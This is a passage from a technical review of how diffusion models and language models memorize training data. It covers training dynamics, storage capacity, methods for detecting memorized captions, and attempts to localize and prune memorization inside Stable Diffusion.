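An input of x = 0.2 is slightly nearer to +1 than to −1. With σ = 1, either point could easily have produced it, so the weights are about 0.60 for +1 and 0.40 for −1, and the denoised value is 0.197. With σ = 0.2, the noise would have had to move −1 by six standard deviations but +1 by only four, so +1 is far more likely to be the source, and the denoised value is 0.9999.

Generation starts with a lot of noise, where the denoised value is close to the average of the training set, and ends with very little noise, where it is almost equal to the nearest training point. The process can therefore end only at −1 or +1. This denoiser would never generate 0.5, even if the two training points came from a population that fills the whole interval between them. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that for images too, the exact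 minimizer always reproduces training data unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Many neural networks can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, but Marion and Wu (2026) stress in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model can't, because at its lowest training loss it produces nothing new.

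Real image generators mostly produce new pictures, so training must stop before the loss reaches its minimum. The ideal denoiser, which attains that minimum, memorizes every training image, so it can't explain why a real model memorizes some images and not others. It would output duplicated images more often, but it would also output images that appear only once in the training data. The explanation has to lie in what a network learns as it approaches the minimum, and in what order.

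### Good images first, copies later

Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on small greyscale versions of celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset, using training sets of 128 to 32,768 images. During training they repeatedly generated 10,000 pictures and measured their quality with FID, a standard score for large sets of generated images. They counted a picture as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

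With a network of 4 million parameters, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. The first copies appeared after about 300 steps per training image, so doubling the training set doubled the time to memorization. In the run with 1,024 images, the model produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47.2% of its pictures were copies at 1.62 million. With 32,768 images, the loss on training images was still close to the loss on unseen ones after 11 million steps.

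The model thus makes good new images for a period, which is longer for larger training sets and disappears for very small ones. At 300 steps per image, a model trained on about 330 images would begin to copy just as its image quality levelled off.

In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) independently found the same proportionality on CIFAR-10 with much larger networks of about 500 million parameters. They also trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA images, with no image in common, and had both generate pictures from the same starting noise. Early in training, the two models produced nearly identical faces. Once memorization began, the faces diverged and each model's output moved towards its own training set. Before memorization, the models had evidently learned properties of faces in general rather than of the particular photographs.

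The figure of 300 steps per image is specific to this experiment. Each step used 512 images (for all but the smallest sets), so the CelebA model had processed every image about 150,000 times before it began to copy. Favero and colleagues used larger networks and a faster optimizer, Adam. Their model with 16,384 training images produced about 1% copies after only 16 steps per image, or about 2,000 passes through the data. Bonnaire and colleagues found, on synthetic data, that Adam greatly shortened both times but left the time to memorization proportional to the size of the training set.

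Marion and Wu confirmed the proportionality on CIFAR-10. They consider it largely settled that big diffusion models mostly avoid memorization because their training ends long before memorization would begin. This is plausible for the typical image, since no developer trains for thousands of passes over hundreds of millions of pictures. But the experiments used small images or small training sets, and a rule for when copying begins doesn't explain which images a model copies first.

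### Why copying takes so long

The two-point example shows why the ideal denoiser is hard to learn. The slope of the curve tanh(x/σ²) at zero increases from 1 at σ = 1 to 25 at σ = 0.2, where the curve is close to a step from −1 to +1. With thousands of training images, the ideal denoiser at low noise has such a step wherever the nearest training image changes.

Neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn smooth functions before functions with abrupt changes, a tendency known as spectral bias. Bonnaire and colleagues think this is probably why memorization is delayed. In their explanation, the network first learns a smooth function close to the score of the whole population of faces, and only much later learns the abrupt changes that single out individual photographs.

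Generalization and memorization provably happen on separate timescales in a simpler network, which has two layers and trains only the second. Each component of the solution has its own learning speed, given by an eigenvalue of a matrix that describes how the first layer responds to the training data. When the network has far more parameters than there are training examples, these eigenvalues form two well-separated groups. The large ones govern generalization and don't depend on the number of examples. The small ones govern memorization, which takes time proportional to the number of examples.

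Favero and colleagues give a more intuitive derivation, also for a simplified learner (kernel regression). To memorize an image, a model has to learn a pull towards that image in its immediate neighbourhood. With P training images, only 1/P of the noisy inputs lie in that neighbourhood, so an error there adds little to the average loss and training corrects it slowly. The features that faces share affect all the inputs at once, so the time it takes to learn them doesn't depend on P. The resulting lower bound on the time to memorization is

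τ_mem ≳ P / σ^ν

where ν depends on the kernel. The bound also grows as the noise level σ falls, which fits the observation that copying depends on the last, nearly noiseless steps.

For the delay to be useful, the training set must also be large enough to teach the general rules. Favero and colleagues tested this with an artificial grammar, which let them check whether each generated string was valid. A diffusion model needed about 4,096 examples to learn all of the grammar's rules. A model trained on 256 strings produced valid output only once it had begun to copy, while one trained on 16,384 produced mostly valid new strings well before it copied any. When they trained a text diffusion model on Wikipedia, the time it took to memorize was again proportional to the size of the training set.

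### Model size, architecture and learning rate

A network with too few parameters can't represent the ideal denoiser. Bonnaire and colleagues therefore expect that every network has a training set size above which it won't memorize, no matter how long it trains. Consistent with this, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that smaller models stopped memorizing at smaller training set sizes than larger models did, both on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of churches.

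Below that threshold, a model's size mainly affects how soon it produces good images and how soon it starts to memorize. Bonnaire and colleagues compared networks of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters and found that doubling the width halved the training time before good images appeared and before the first copies did. Marion and Wu tested a wider range, from 3 to 201 million parameters, and also found that larger models memorized sooner, though they reached better image quality before memorizing. More data also improves quality but delays memorization. Marion and Wu conclude that the ratio of model capacity to data can't be the whole explanation, since either raising or lowering it can improve the images.

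The design of the network matters too. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), as described by Marion and Wu, argue that convolutional diffusion models can produce new images because each output pixel depends on a limited neighbourhood and the network applies the same weights everywhere in the image. A network with these restrictions can't easily tell which training image a patch belongs to, so it can combine patches from several. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) lists several other tendencies that might keep a network from learning the ideal denoiser, including a preference for smooth or linear functions. It also notes that the theory of convolutional models did not establish where memorization begins in more powerful networks trained on complex images.

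A high learning rate may also prevent memorization. Gradient descent with large steps can't settle in a minimum whose walls are too steep, and the minimum for the ideal denoiser is typically very steep. In Marion and Wu's experiments, memorization at higher learning rates came later than the expected speed-up would predict. However, this effect appeared during training, and the theory covers only the point where training finally settles.

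These explanations are compatible, but no experiment has measured how much each contributes in a large text-to-image model. They also apply equally to all training images, so none of them alone explains why a generator memorizes only a few.

### What a language model gains by storing text

A language model's loss also rewards copying. Most long passages appear only once in the training data, so given the beginning of such a passage, the model minimizes its loss by assigning probability 1 to the token that followed. No model can do this for trillions of tokens, but storing some texts lowers the loss far more than storing others.

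If a model has learned only that the next token in a ten-digit phone number is a digit, it gives the correct digit a probability of 0.1. With one token per digit, the loss is 2.3 per digit and 23 for the whole number, and memorizing the number would remove nearly all of it. A familiar ten-token phrase whose tokens the model already predicts with a probability of 0.9 has a total loss of about 1, so memorizing it would reduce the loss much less.

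Repetition multiplies the gain. If the phone number appears 50 times in the training data, storing it once saves 50 × 23 = 1,150. Storing text therefore lowers the loss most when the text is both hard to predict and often repeated. Gradient descent doesn't calculate whether a string is worth storing, but each additional copy pushes the weights in much the same direction, so a repeated string affects them more.

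### How much can a language model store?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the storage capacity of language models in bits. Their method uses the link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns a text the probability p, a program can use the model to compress the text to about −log₂ p bits, so a higher probability means a shorter compressed version.

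With ordinary text, some of this saving comes from learning general patterns in the language. Morris and colleagues therefore first trained models on random tokens, which have no general patterns to learn. Each token was drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so encoding it took 11 bits, and encoding a 64-token sequence took 704. Any reduction below 704 bits had to come from memorizing that particular sequence. They added up the savings over the whole training set and repeated the experiment with larger and larger training sets.

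The models memorized small training sets completely. As the sets grew, the total amount memorized rose, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 of the random sequences. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised the average memorized only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so models use little of the extra precision for memorization.

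If the figure also holds for large models, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues note that Meta trained a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times what it could store. Such a model can memorize only a tiny fraction of its training data verbatim, but it has ample room for individual works, since a novel takes up less than a megabyte. A low average rate of memorization is therefore compatible with the near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B.

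Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with carefully deduplicated web text. To separate memorization from general knowledge of the language, they compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text. The information memorized about particular passages rose with the size of the training set until the model was full, then declined as general patterns replaced it. Performance on unseen text was worst when the training data roughly filled the model, and it improved rapidly as the training set grew further. One theory, they write, is that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to use the same information for many passages. With the largest training sets, the models completed training passages correctly no more often than unseen ones, so their correct completions came from predictable phrasing.

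The figure of 3.6 bits doesn't hold for all transformers. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method to small transformers that had to learn a random label for each input, and measured only about 0.785 bits per parameter. They also trained their models on division in modular arithmetic, a task with a compact general rule, and separately measured how long the same models took to memorize an equal amount of random data. Models that learned the rule faster than they memorized random data generalized at once, without first memorizing the training set, even when all of it would have fitted into their weights.

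In these experiments, larger models memorized faster. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, memorization took about 37 passes through the data when the data filled a tenth of the model's capacity, and about 3,100 when it filled half. Their tasks are much simpler than language, but the result resembles the findings for image diffusion in that whether a model memorizes depends both on its capacity and on how fast it memorizes compared with how fast it learns the general rule.

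### Rare text and the long tail

Morris and colleagues found that even a model trained on far more text than it could store had memorized some passages well. They had removed duplicates from the training data, so duplication can't be the reason. The passages with the rarest words were typically the most memorized. In a model with 20 million parameters, trained on mostly English text, 17 of the 20 most memorized passages contained text in other languages, chiefly Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. Given a single token, the model could reproduce an entire Japanese sequence. This fits the phone-number calculation, because a model that has learned mainly English is very bad at predicting Japanese, and storing a Japanese passage greatly improves its predictions of that passage.

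*Memory Dial* (2026) seems to find the opposite. It grouped natural text by how common its tokens were and concluded that models memorize the most common text more readily than rare text. But it measured how well a model predicts a passage overall, and common text is easier to predict even without memorization. Morris and colleagues accounted for this by subtracting what a reference model could predict. The averages published in *Memory Dial* also give its conclusion little support, since the loss was slightly higher for the most common text than for the middle group (27.21 against 26.58, where lower means stronger memorization).

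Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that a model may need to memorize rare examples to be accurate. His argument concerns classification, such as naming the species of bird in a photograph. Natural data have a long tail, with a few common species and very many rare ones. If only one training photograph is labelled as a particular species, the model can't distinguish a typical member of a rare species from a mislabelled picture of a common one. Memorizing the label gives the model a chance of classifying later pictures of that species correctly, whereas otherwise it would probably get them all wrong. Memorizing a few wrong labels does little harm.

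Learning from single examples can improve a model's accuracy considerably. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 training photographs are the only examples of their species, and each of these species appears in about one in 10,000 future pictures. Together, these species account for about 20% of future pictures, so a model that learned nothing from single examples could lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy.

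Morris and colleagues point out that Feldman's notion of memorization concerns the link between an input and its label, not the input itself. A model can name the bird in a photograph without being able to redraw the photograph. Feldman's argument extends more naturally to language models than to image generators, since predicting the next token is a kind of classification and a rare name or date may appear in only one document. That could justify storing the name or date, but hardly the wording of the whole page. The benefit of memorization is even less clear for diffusion models, because a model that fitted every training image exactly could produce only copies.

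The extraction results for images also give less support to rarity as an explanation for memorization. The tests in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* recovered none of the most unusual training images from Stable Diffusion and only three from Imagen.

### Equal repetition and extra copies

Bonnaire and colleagues argue that repetition doesn't explain why larger training sets delay memorization. This seems hard to reconcile with the extraction studies, in which models memorized the most duplicated images.

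With a fixed number of images per step, a model trained on a larger set sees each image less often, and this alone might explain why memorization takes longer. To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues used the entire training set at every step, so that after 1,000 steps a model had seen each image 1,000 times, whether the set had 128 images or 512. The time to memorization still grew in proportion to the number of images.

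In that test all images were repeated equally often, whereas a duplicated image appears more often than the others. The derivation by Favero and colleagues accounts for both cases. In a set of P different images, each makes up 1/P of the loss. This share shrinks as the set grows, even if the model sees every image at every step. An image with k copies makes up k/P of the loss, and the same reasoning gives it a time to memorization proportional to P/k. (Favero and colleagues don't discuss duplicates, but the extension is straightforward.)

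By this estimate, Stable Diffusion would learn an image with 100 copies among 160 million as quickly as a single image in a set of 1.6 million. The estimate is rough because it comes from a simplified learner and most duplicates on the web are not exact. But it explains why a model should memorize duplicated images first, and why most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-copies.

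It is unclear whether the number of training steps or the number of passes through the data determines when memorization begins. Favero and colleagues report that changing the number of images per step hardly affected the onset, and conclude that only the number of steps matters. Marion and Wu found that doubling the number of images per step halved the number of steps needed, so memorization began after a roughly constant number of passes, as one would expect if repetition were the cause. Marion and Wu used Adam and small batches, while Bonnaire and colleagues used plain gradient descent with momentum and, in their test of repetition, at most 512 images. Nobody has shown that these differences explain the disagreement. The answer doesn't affect the case of duplicates, because an image with extra copies has a larger share of the loss and also passes through the model more often.

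### Which causes apply to both kinds of model?

The best-supported common cause is how often an example appears relative to the rest of the training data. For language models, *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the effect of repetition the most widely corroborated result in research on memorization. The amount of other data also matters. *Hubble* (2025) tests this by inserting the same texts into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. It calls the weaker memorization of a text surrounded by more data "dilution", which is the counterpart in text of the delay that Bonnaire and colleagues measured in images.

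Model size also affects memorization in both kinds of model. *FictionalQA* reports that larger language models consistently memorize more, and can do it after fewer repetitions. For image diffusion, the controlled evidence comes from the experiments on CelebA and CIFAR-10, which used networks far smaller than commercial image generators.

Longer training also increases memorization in both kinds of model. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) lists training duration, model size and frequency among the factors that earlier studies linked to memorization in language models. But the exact proportionality between training set size and time to memorization has been demonstrated only for diffusion models, including those that generate text. Song and Ye's results suggest a similar competition in ordinary transformers, though only on arithmetic and random labels.

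The effect of an example's content is less certain. Morris and colleagues have good evidence from small models that rare wording favours memorization. However, *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that, at moderate levels of duplication, larger models were less likely to memorize structurally complex passages than simpler ones, while small models showed the opposite pattern. For images, the three pictures from Imagen are too few to establish that unusual content favours memorization.

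## Which parts of a diffusion model are active when it reproduces a training image?

The training data and how long a model trains on it cause memorization. To see what happens inside the network during copying, researchers compare an image generator's computations on captions known to trigger copies with those on ordinary captions. In 2024 they reported three differences, each of which can be used to detect a memorized caption before the picture is finished. Other researchers have tried to trace copying to particular neurons, weights or attention heads. Most of this work uses early versions of Stable Diffusion and the same 500 trigger captions, which come from Webster's search.

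### The gap between two noise estimates

Wen and colleagues measure the distance between the two noise estimates that guidance uses, one with the caption and one without, and average it over the T steps:

d = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ε̂(xₜ, c) − ε̂(xₜ, ∅)‖

Different ordinary prompts, given the same starting noise, often produce pictures with similar layouts and colours, so the noise evidently has a lot of influence on these pictures. When the prompt is a memorized caption, the noise has almost no influence, so the text must have an unusually strong effect.

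They compared the 500 trigger captions with 2,000 other prompts. Measuring the gap at the first step of a single image took 0.2 seconds and identified 76% of the memorized captions, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Using the first ten steps of 32 images raised the detection rate to 98.8%. Comparing 32 finished images with one another by SSCD score identified only 53% and took 79 seconds. Template copies had somewhat smaller gaps than verbatim ones, as expected when only part of the picture is fixed.

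The gap between the model's noise predictions with and without the prompt can also show which words trigger the copying. Wen and colleagues calculated how much this gap changes when each token's embedding is changed slightly. In their examples, changing the two most influential tokens stopped the model from reproducing the training image, while extensive changes to the rest of the prompt did not. Some of the influential tokens were symbols or seemingly trivial words that a person would probably miss.

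### Attention to trigger tokens

The gap is a property of the network's output, so it doesn't show which internal parts produce it. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) studied cross-attention, where each region of the image divides its attention among the tokens of the prompt. The text encoder adds a start marker before the prompt, and an end marker and padding after it. Because the encoder reads from left to right, the start marker contains no information about the prompt, while the end marker and padding summarize all of it.

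With ordinary prompts, the start marker receives more than 80% of the attention on average, so the image takes in rather little text. With memorized captions, much of the attention goes to a few trigger tokens instead, which may be words or the summary tokens at the end. Ren and colleagues measured the difference by entropy:

E = −Σᵢ āᵢ log āᵢ

where āᵢ is the average attention to token i. Entropy is low when one token gets nearly everything. Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.39, and weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.09.

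Late in generation, attention entropy is higher for memorized captions than for ordinary prompts. Attention to a memorized caption concentrates on its trigger tokens, but with an ordinary prompt almost all attention by then goes to the start marker. At the first step, entropy is lower for memorized captions, because the model needs only the trigger tokens, whereas it needs information from many words of an ordinary prompt to establish what the picture will show.

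The triggers also depend on the type of copy. Copies of a caption's own paired image depend more on the summary tokens, which represent the caption as a whole, while template copies depend more on words shared by a group of similar captions.

To test whether copying depends on these tokens, Ren and colleagues hid tokens one by one, starting with those that received the least attention. Pictures from memorized captions hardly changed even when 60% of the tokens were hidden, while ordinary pictures changed much sooner. Once more than 90% were hidden, the memorized pictures changed faster. In another test, they hid the summary tokens and increased the attention to the start marker, which reduced average similarity to the training image from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3. The unusual attention therefore helps produce the copy.

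### A sharp peak in the probability landscape

Jeon, Kim and No (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes*, describe memorization through the curvature of the log-probability of noisy images. The score is the slope of this log-probability, and the Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature. A large negative eigenvalue of the Hessian means that the log-probability curves steeply downwards in one direction. Around a memorized image it does so in many directions, because the model gives little probability to variations of that image.

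The log-probability of a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation s has curvature −1/s² everywhere. The curvature is −1 for s = 1 and −100 for the much narrower peak with s = 0.1.

Jeon and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits, with a single "9" repeated many times and many different "3"s. The memorized 9 had more and larger negative eigenvalues than the 3s, even at the first denoising step. In Stable Diffusion, memorized captions also produced sharper peaks than ordinary ones at both the first and the last step.

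This account helps to explain why Wen's gap works. Suppose that without a caption the distribution is a Gaussian of width s, and that the caption narrows it to s_c without moving its centre. The average squared gap between the two scores is then

(1/s_c² − 1/s²)² · s_c²

Narrowing the distribution from 1 to 0.1 gives a squared gap of about 98, while narrowing it from 1 to 0.9 gives only 0.04.

The more general formula in Jeon and colleagues' paper has another term, which grows as the caption moves the centre of the distribution. A large gap can therefore arise because the caption shifts the distribution a long way, as well as because it sharpens it. This matters most at the first step, where, according to Kim and colleagues' analysis, the gap mainly reflects how far the training image is from the average of all training images. The gap should therefore be smaller for a memorized image that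 resembles the average.

Jeon and colleagues also built a more sensitive detector. It multiplies the gap by the difference in curvature, which gives more weight to steep directions. With one step and four images per caption, it identified 98.2% of memorized captions at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Wen's measure needed five steps and 16 images to do as well.

### How reliable are the three signs?

Jeon and colleagues tested their detector alongside the earlier ones. Lian, Cai and colleagues later retested all three in a preprint, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026). The table gives each detector's AUC on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen memorized caption above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5.

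| Sign | Original test | Test by Jeon and colleagues | Test by Lian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between noise estimates (first step in the first two tests) | 0.960 | 0.976 | 0.943 |
| Attention entropy, last steps | 0.9998 | 0.606 | 0.957 (version not specified) |
| Attention entropy, one layer at the first step | 0.993 | 0.846 | see above |
| Sharpness, first step | 0.987 | the original test | 0.990 |

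The gap and the sharpness measure performed well in Jeon's test, but attention entropy did much worse there than in Ren's. Ren and colleagues took all their ordinary prompts from ChatGPT, so their detector may partly have been distinguishing web captions from machine-written text. Jeon and colleagues mixed prompts from several sources. Lian and colleagues did too and still obtained 0.957, so the choice of prompts can't be the whole explanation.

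A detector with an AUC close to 1 can also have practical weaknesses. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Wen's detector found 76% of memorized captions in its original test, 89.6% in Jeon's and only 34.3% in Lian's. A company screening millions of mostly harmless prompts would care more about this detection rate than about the AUC.

All three ideas remain in use. In *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, Asthana and Belagiannis (2026) report that recent detectors still rely mainly on the size of the gap. They also use its direction, because at low noise the caption's contribution for a memorized image points in much the same direction as the score without a caption. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) still looks for tokens that attract outlying amounts of attention.

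Detection methods have changed more than the models and captions used to test them. *Broken Memories* (2026) tests its detector on 500 known captions with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. Lian and colleagues tried the same captions on Stable Diffusion 3, which replaces the U-Net with a transformer, and only 32 of the 500 produced images with an SSCD score above 0.30. Even that score is far below the usual threshold for a copy. The detectors' success on older models is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform on newer ones.

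### NeMo: searching for neurons

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched for the individual neurons responsible for reproducing each training image. They focused on the value layers of cross-attention, which process the text. Blocking value layers in the first half and middle of the U-Net reduced copying most. Blocking key layers often produced images that didn't follow the prompt, and switching off neurons in convolutional layers didn't stop the copying.

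To measure memorization quickly, NeMo first runs one denoising step from several starting noises and subtracts each starting noise from the corresponding noise estimate. It compares the results by SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity. Higher similarity means that the starting noise has less effect. Hintersdorf and colleagues set the threshold for memorization at an SSIM of 0.428, one standard deviation above the mean for 50,000 LAION captions.

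The next stage looks for neurons that respond unusually strongly or weakly to the caption. For each neuron, the program calculates

z = (activation for this caption − mean activation) / standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken from ordinary prompts. If a neuron's activation is normally 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, an activation of 0.5 gives z = 6. The program switches off every neuron whose z-score is above 5 or below −5 and measures the similarity again. If it's still over the limit, the program lowers the threshold by 0.25, adds the most active neurons of each layer, and repeats the test.

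This produces too many candidates, so the program then switches them back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one. If the similarity stays below the limit with a neuron back on, the program removes that neuron from the list. This stage reduced the median number of neurons from 26.5 to 4 for verbatim copies and from 674.5 to 21 for template copies.

Switching off the remaining neurons reduced the median SSCD score of verbatim copies from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers reduced it only to 0.80. A single neuron was enough for 28 captions, and five or fewer were enough for two thirds of the verbatim copies. About a third of the template copies involved 50 or more neurons.

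The evidence for template copies is weaker. SSCD misses partial copies, so template copies scored only 0.04 against the training image before the intervention and 0.05 after it. Hintersdorf and colleagues therefore compared the pictures generated before and after the intervention, and found little similarity. This shows that the pictures changed, but not that the copied part was gone.

Some neurons were involved in many copies. Two in the first value layer, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim captions. The model is unlikely to store a particular podcast cover in a neuron that many covers share. A value layer also receives only the text embedding, so for a given caption its neurons have the same activations at every step, whatever the picture looks like so far.

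Hintersdorf and colleagues write that these neurons trigger the copying, while other parts of the U-Net, such as convolutional and fully connected layers, carry it out. They also describe single neurons as "responsible for memorizing particular training samples", which can easily be read as a claim that the neurons store the images. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that the model needs these neurons to reproduce a training image from its caption.

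### Wanda: searching for weights

In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) instead searched the second, or output, layer of the feed-forward network in each of the U-Net's transformer blocks. Unlike the value layers, this layer processes the developing image, so it could plausibly hold visual content.

They borrowed the Wanda score, which other researchers had developed for pruning networks. For the weight that connects input j to output i, the score is

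Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Hⱼ‖

where ‖Hⱼ‖ is the overall size of input j's activations across a group of prompts. A weight of 0.2 on an input of size 10 scores 2, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 scores only 0.5. A small weight can therefore matter more than a large one if its input is very active.

Chavhan and colleagues calculated the scores for groups of ten memorized captions. For each output, they selected the 1% of weights with the highest scores, then kept only those that scored higher with the captions than with an empty prompt. They combined the selections from the first few denoising steps and set those weights to zero, about 1% of the weights in these layers.

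Different groups of ten captions led to very similar selections for pruning, especially in the early downsampling blocks and the upsampling blocks. Pruning based on any one group also reduced copying for captions outside it. Chavhan and colleagues conclude that memorized images share a small region of the network and that a single edit can deal with all of them.

The region is small partly because the procedure never selects more than the top 1% of weights at any one step. The overlap is also hard to interpret because the procedure uses an empty prompt for comparison. Weights that respond to any caption could pass this test, and different groups of captions would then share them whether or not the model had memorized their images. Comparing the selected weights with those selected for ordinary captions would help show whether the overlap is specific to memorization.

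They also tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 after fine-tuning it on a set of photographs in which 100 images appeared 50 times each. Before pruning, an extraction attack flagged nine of the 100, of which eight were real copies. After pruning, it flagged none. This result is encouraging, but it involves only eight copied images, and the attack relied on captions. Kowalczuk and colleagues later tested both NeMo and Wanda with inputs other than captions.

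### A few attention heads in the early layers

Lian and colleagues studied whole attention heads, which are larger units than neurons. Under guidance, each head produces two attention maps, A_c with the caption and A_∅ without it. Their semantic-control score measures how much the maps differ:

S = 1 − cos(A_c, A_∅)

The score is 0 if the caption makes no difference to how the head distributes its attention, and higher if it makes a large one. With ordinary prompts the scores within a layer were fairly even. With memorized captions, a few heads in the first four of the 16 cross-attention layers stood out, and mostly the same heads did so throughout generation. (The threshold for an outlier was low, at 0.15 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile, where statisticians commonly use 1.5.)

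To test whether these heads matter, Lian and colleagues weakened or silenced three heads in each of the first four layers. Targeting the three highest-scoring heads greatly reduced copying, while targeting the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect. Targeting three random heads had a moderate effect, presumably because random choices sometimes include high-scoring heads.

They then developed a milder intervention that removes only the component of the high-scoring heads' output that points in the direction of the caption's effect. These figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 show that the results differ by layer. The CLIP score measures how well the picture matches the prompt.

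| Layers treated | SSCD score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.301 |
| 0–3 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| 4–7 | 0.426 | 0.269 |
| 8–11 | 0.441 | 0.293 |
| 12–15 | 0.396 | 0.297 |
| 4–15 | 0.218 | 0.193 |
| All | 0.069 | 0.174 |

The first four layers clearly matter most, which agrees with Hintersdorf and colleagues, who found most of the neurons responsible for verbatim copies in the early value layers. But treating the other twelve layers together also reduced copying considerably, although it made the images match the prompt less well. Lian and colleagues note that the early layers may look more important than they are, because a change there passes through all the later layers.

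Heads with a high semantic-control score are those through which the caption strongly affects the image, so weakening them is bound to weaken the caption's influence. But for 500 ordinary captions, weakening them barely changed the CLIP score, which went from 0.3386 to 0.3390. Memorized captions therefore depend unusually heavily on these heads. This makes the heads good targets for preventing a copy, but it isn't evidence that they store the training image.

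Lian and colleagues also compared the attention heads they selected with the neurons NeMo identified, since each value neuron belongs to one head. The heads contained 61.40% of NeMo's neurons overall and 77.14% of those in layers 0–3. Lian and colleagues don't say how much overlap to expect by chance. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has eight heads in each of these layers, so three heads picked at random would contain 37.5% of a layer's neurons. If they used their standard setting of three heads per layer, the overlap in the early layers is about twice the chance level. The two methods broadly agree, but both select parts that respond strongly to the caption, so their agreement doesn't establish where the image is stored.

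### Spiky and balanced activations

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, address storage directly, in a network simple enough to analyse mathematically. It has one hidden layer, whose neurons output zero when their input is negative:

f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁ᵀx)

They proved that if this network has at least as many hidden neurons as training images, and the images differ enough from one another, the training loss has a local minimum where each training image appears, up to a scaling factor, as a column of the weights. One neuron then corresponds to each image. A noisy version of an image activates its neuron and few or no others, and that neuron adds the stored image to the output.

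If a stored image's vector has length 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, then by the formula (without weight decay), the network's output for the clean image is that image multiplied by 1/(1 + 0.2²), or about 0.96. The network therefore reproduces the image almost perfectly from a single column of weights. Zhang and colleagues call the activations "spiky" because a few neurons are very active and the rest are nearly inactive.

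When there are many similar images and too few neurons to store them all, the weights capture the main ways the images vary. An input then activates many neurons moderately, which Zhang and colleagues call a balanced representation. When they trained such a network on five celebrity portraits, the portraits were visible in its weights, but with 10,000 portraits the weights showed general features of faces. Real training sets are uneven, so a single model can store images from sparsely covered regions of the data and generalize where examples are plentiful.

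The theorem requires any two training images to have a negative inner product, which roughly means that they point away from each other. At most d + 1 vectors in d dimensions can meet this condition. In Stable Diffusion's latent space the limit would be 16,385 images, but the training set has many millions. Zhang and colleagues say that the assumption mainly simplifies the proof and that similar conclusions hold more generally. The storage solution is also only one of many local minima, although they cite evidence that common training methods favour it.

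The same contrast appeared in much larger models, including Stable Diffusion 1.4, where memorized images produced spiky activations and new images produced balanced ones. This difference made it possible to detect memorized images without the prompt. Adding a vector to the activations also altered new images but had less effect on memorized ones.

Researchers can read the training image directly from the small network's weights, but in Stable Diffusion they have observed only the activations that such storage would produce. A few very active neurons might store the image, or they might pass on a strong signal that other layers turn into the image. The theory makes the first possibility plausible but doesn't rule out the second.

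### Carrying the caption or storing the picture

In the localization experiments, researchers give the model a caption that normally produces a copy, disable part of the network, and check whether the copy still appears. If it disappears, the disabled part was necessary for that caption to produce the copy. But many parts can each be necessary for the same copy, so disabling any one of them would prevent it. This would explain how Hintersdorf and colleagues could prevent copying by disabling a few value neurons, Chavhan and colleagues by deleting feed-forward weights, and Lian and colleagues by weakening attention heads.

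Jeon and colleagues prevented copying by optimizing only the starting noise. They did not change the model's weights or the caption, so the model still contained whatever it needed to reproduce the image.

Cyclic denoising separates the caption from the picture more directly, because some runs preserved the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz without a prompt. Those runs had no caption, so value neurons responding to her caption can't have maintained the portrait. At least for the few known images that persist this way, the network can restore the picture without the pathway that NeMo disables.

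## Does pruning remove a memorized image from a diffusion model?

Pruning can stop a caption from producing a memorized image, but the image usually stays in the model. Kowalczuk and colleagues found other inputs that make a pruned model reproduce the image. Two pruning methods failed this test, including NeMo, which team members Hintersdorf and Struppek had developed.

### Searching for another trigger

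Stable Diffusion 1.4 conditions its denoising network on a text embedding of 59,136 numbers. Written prompts can produce only some of the possible embeddings, but anyone with the model's weights can bypass the text encoder and supply any numbers they like. An adversarial embedding is one that an optimizer has adjusted until the model produces a chosen image.

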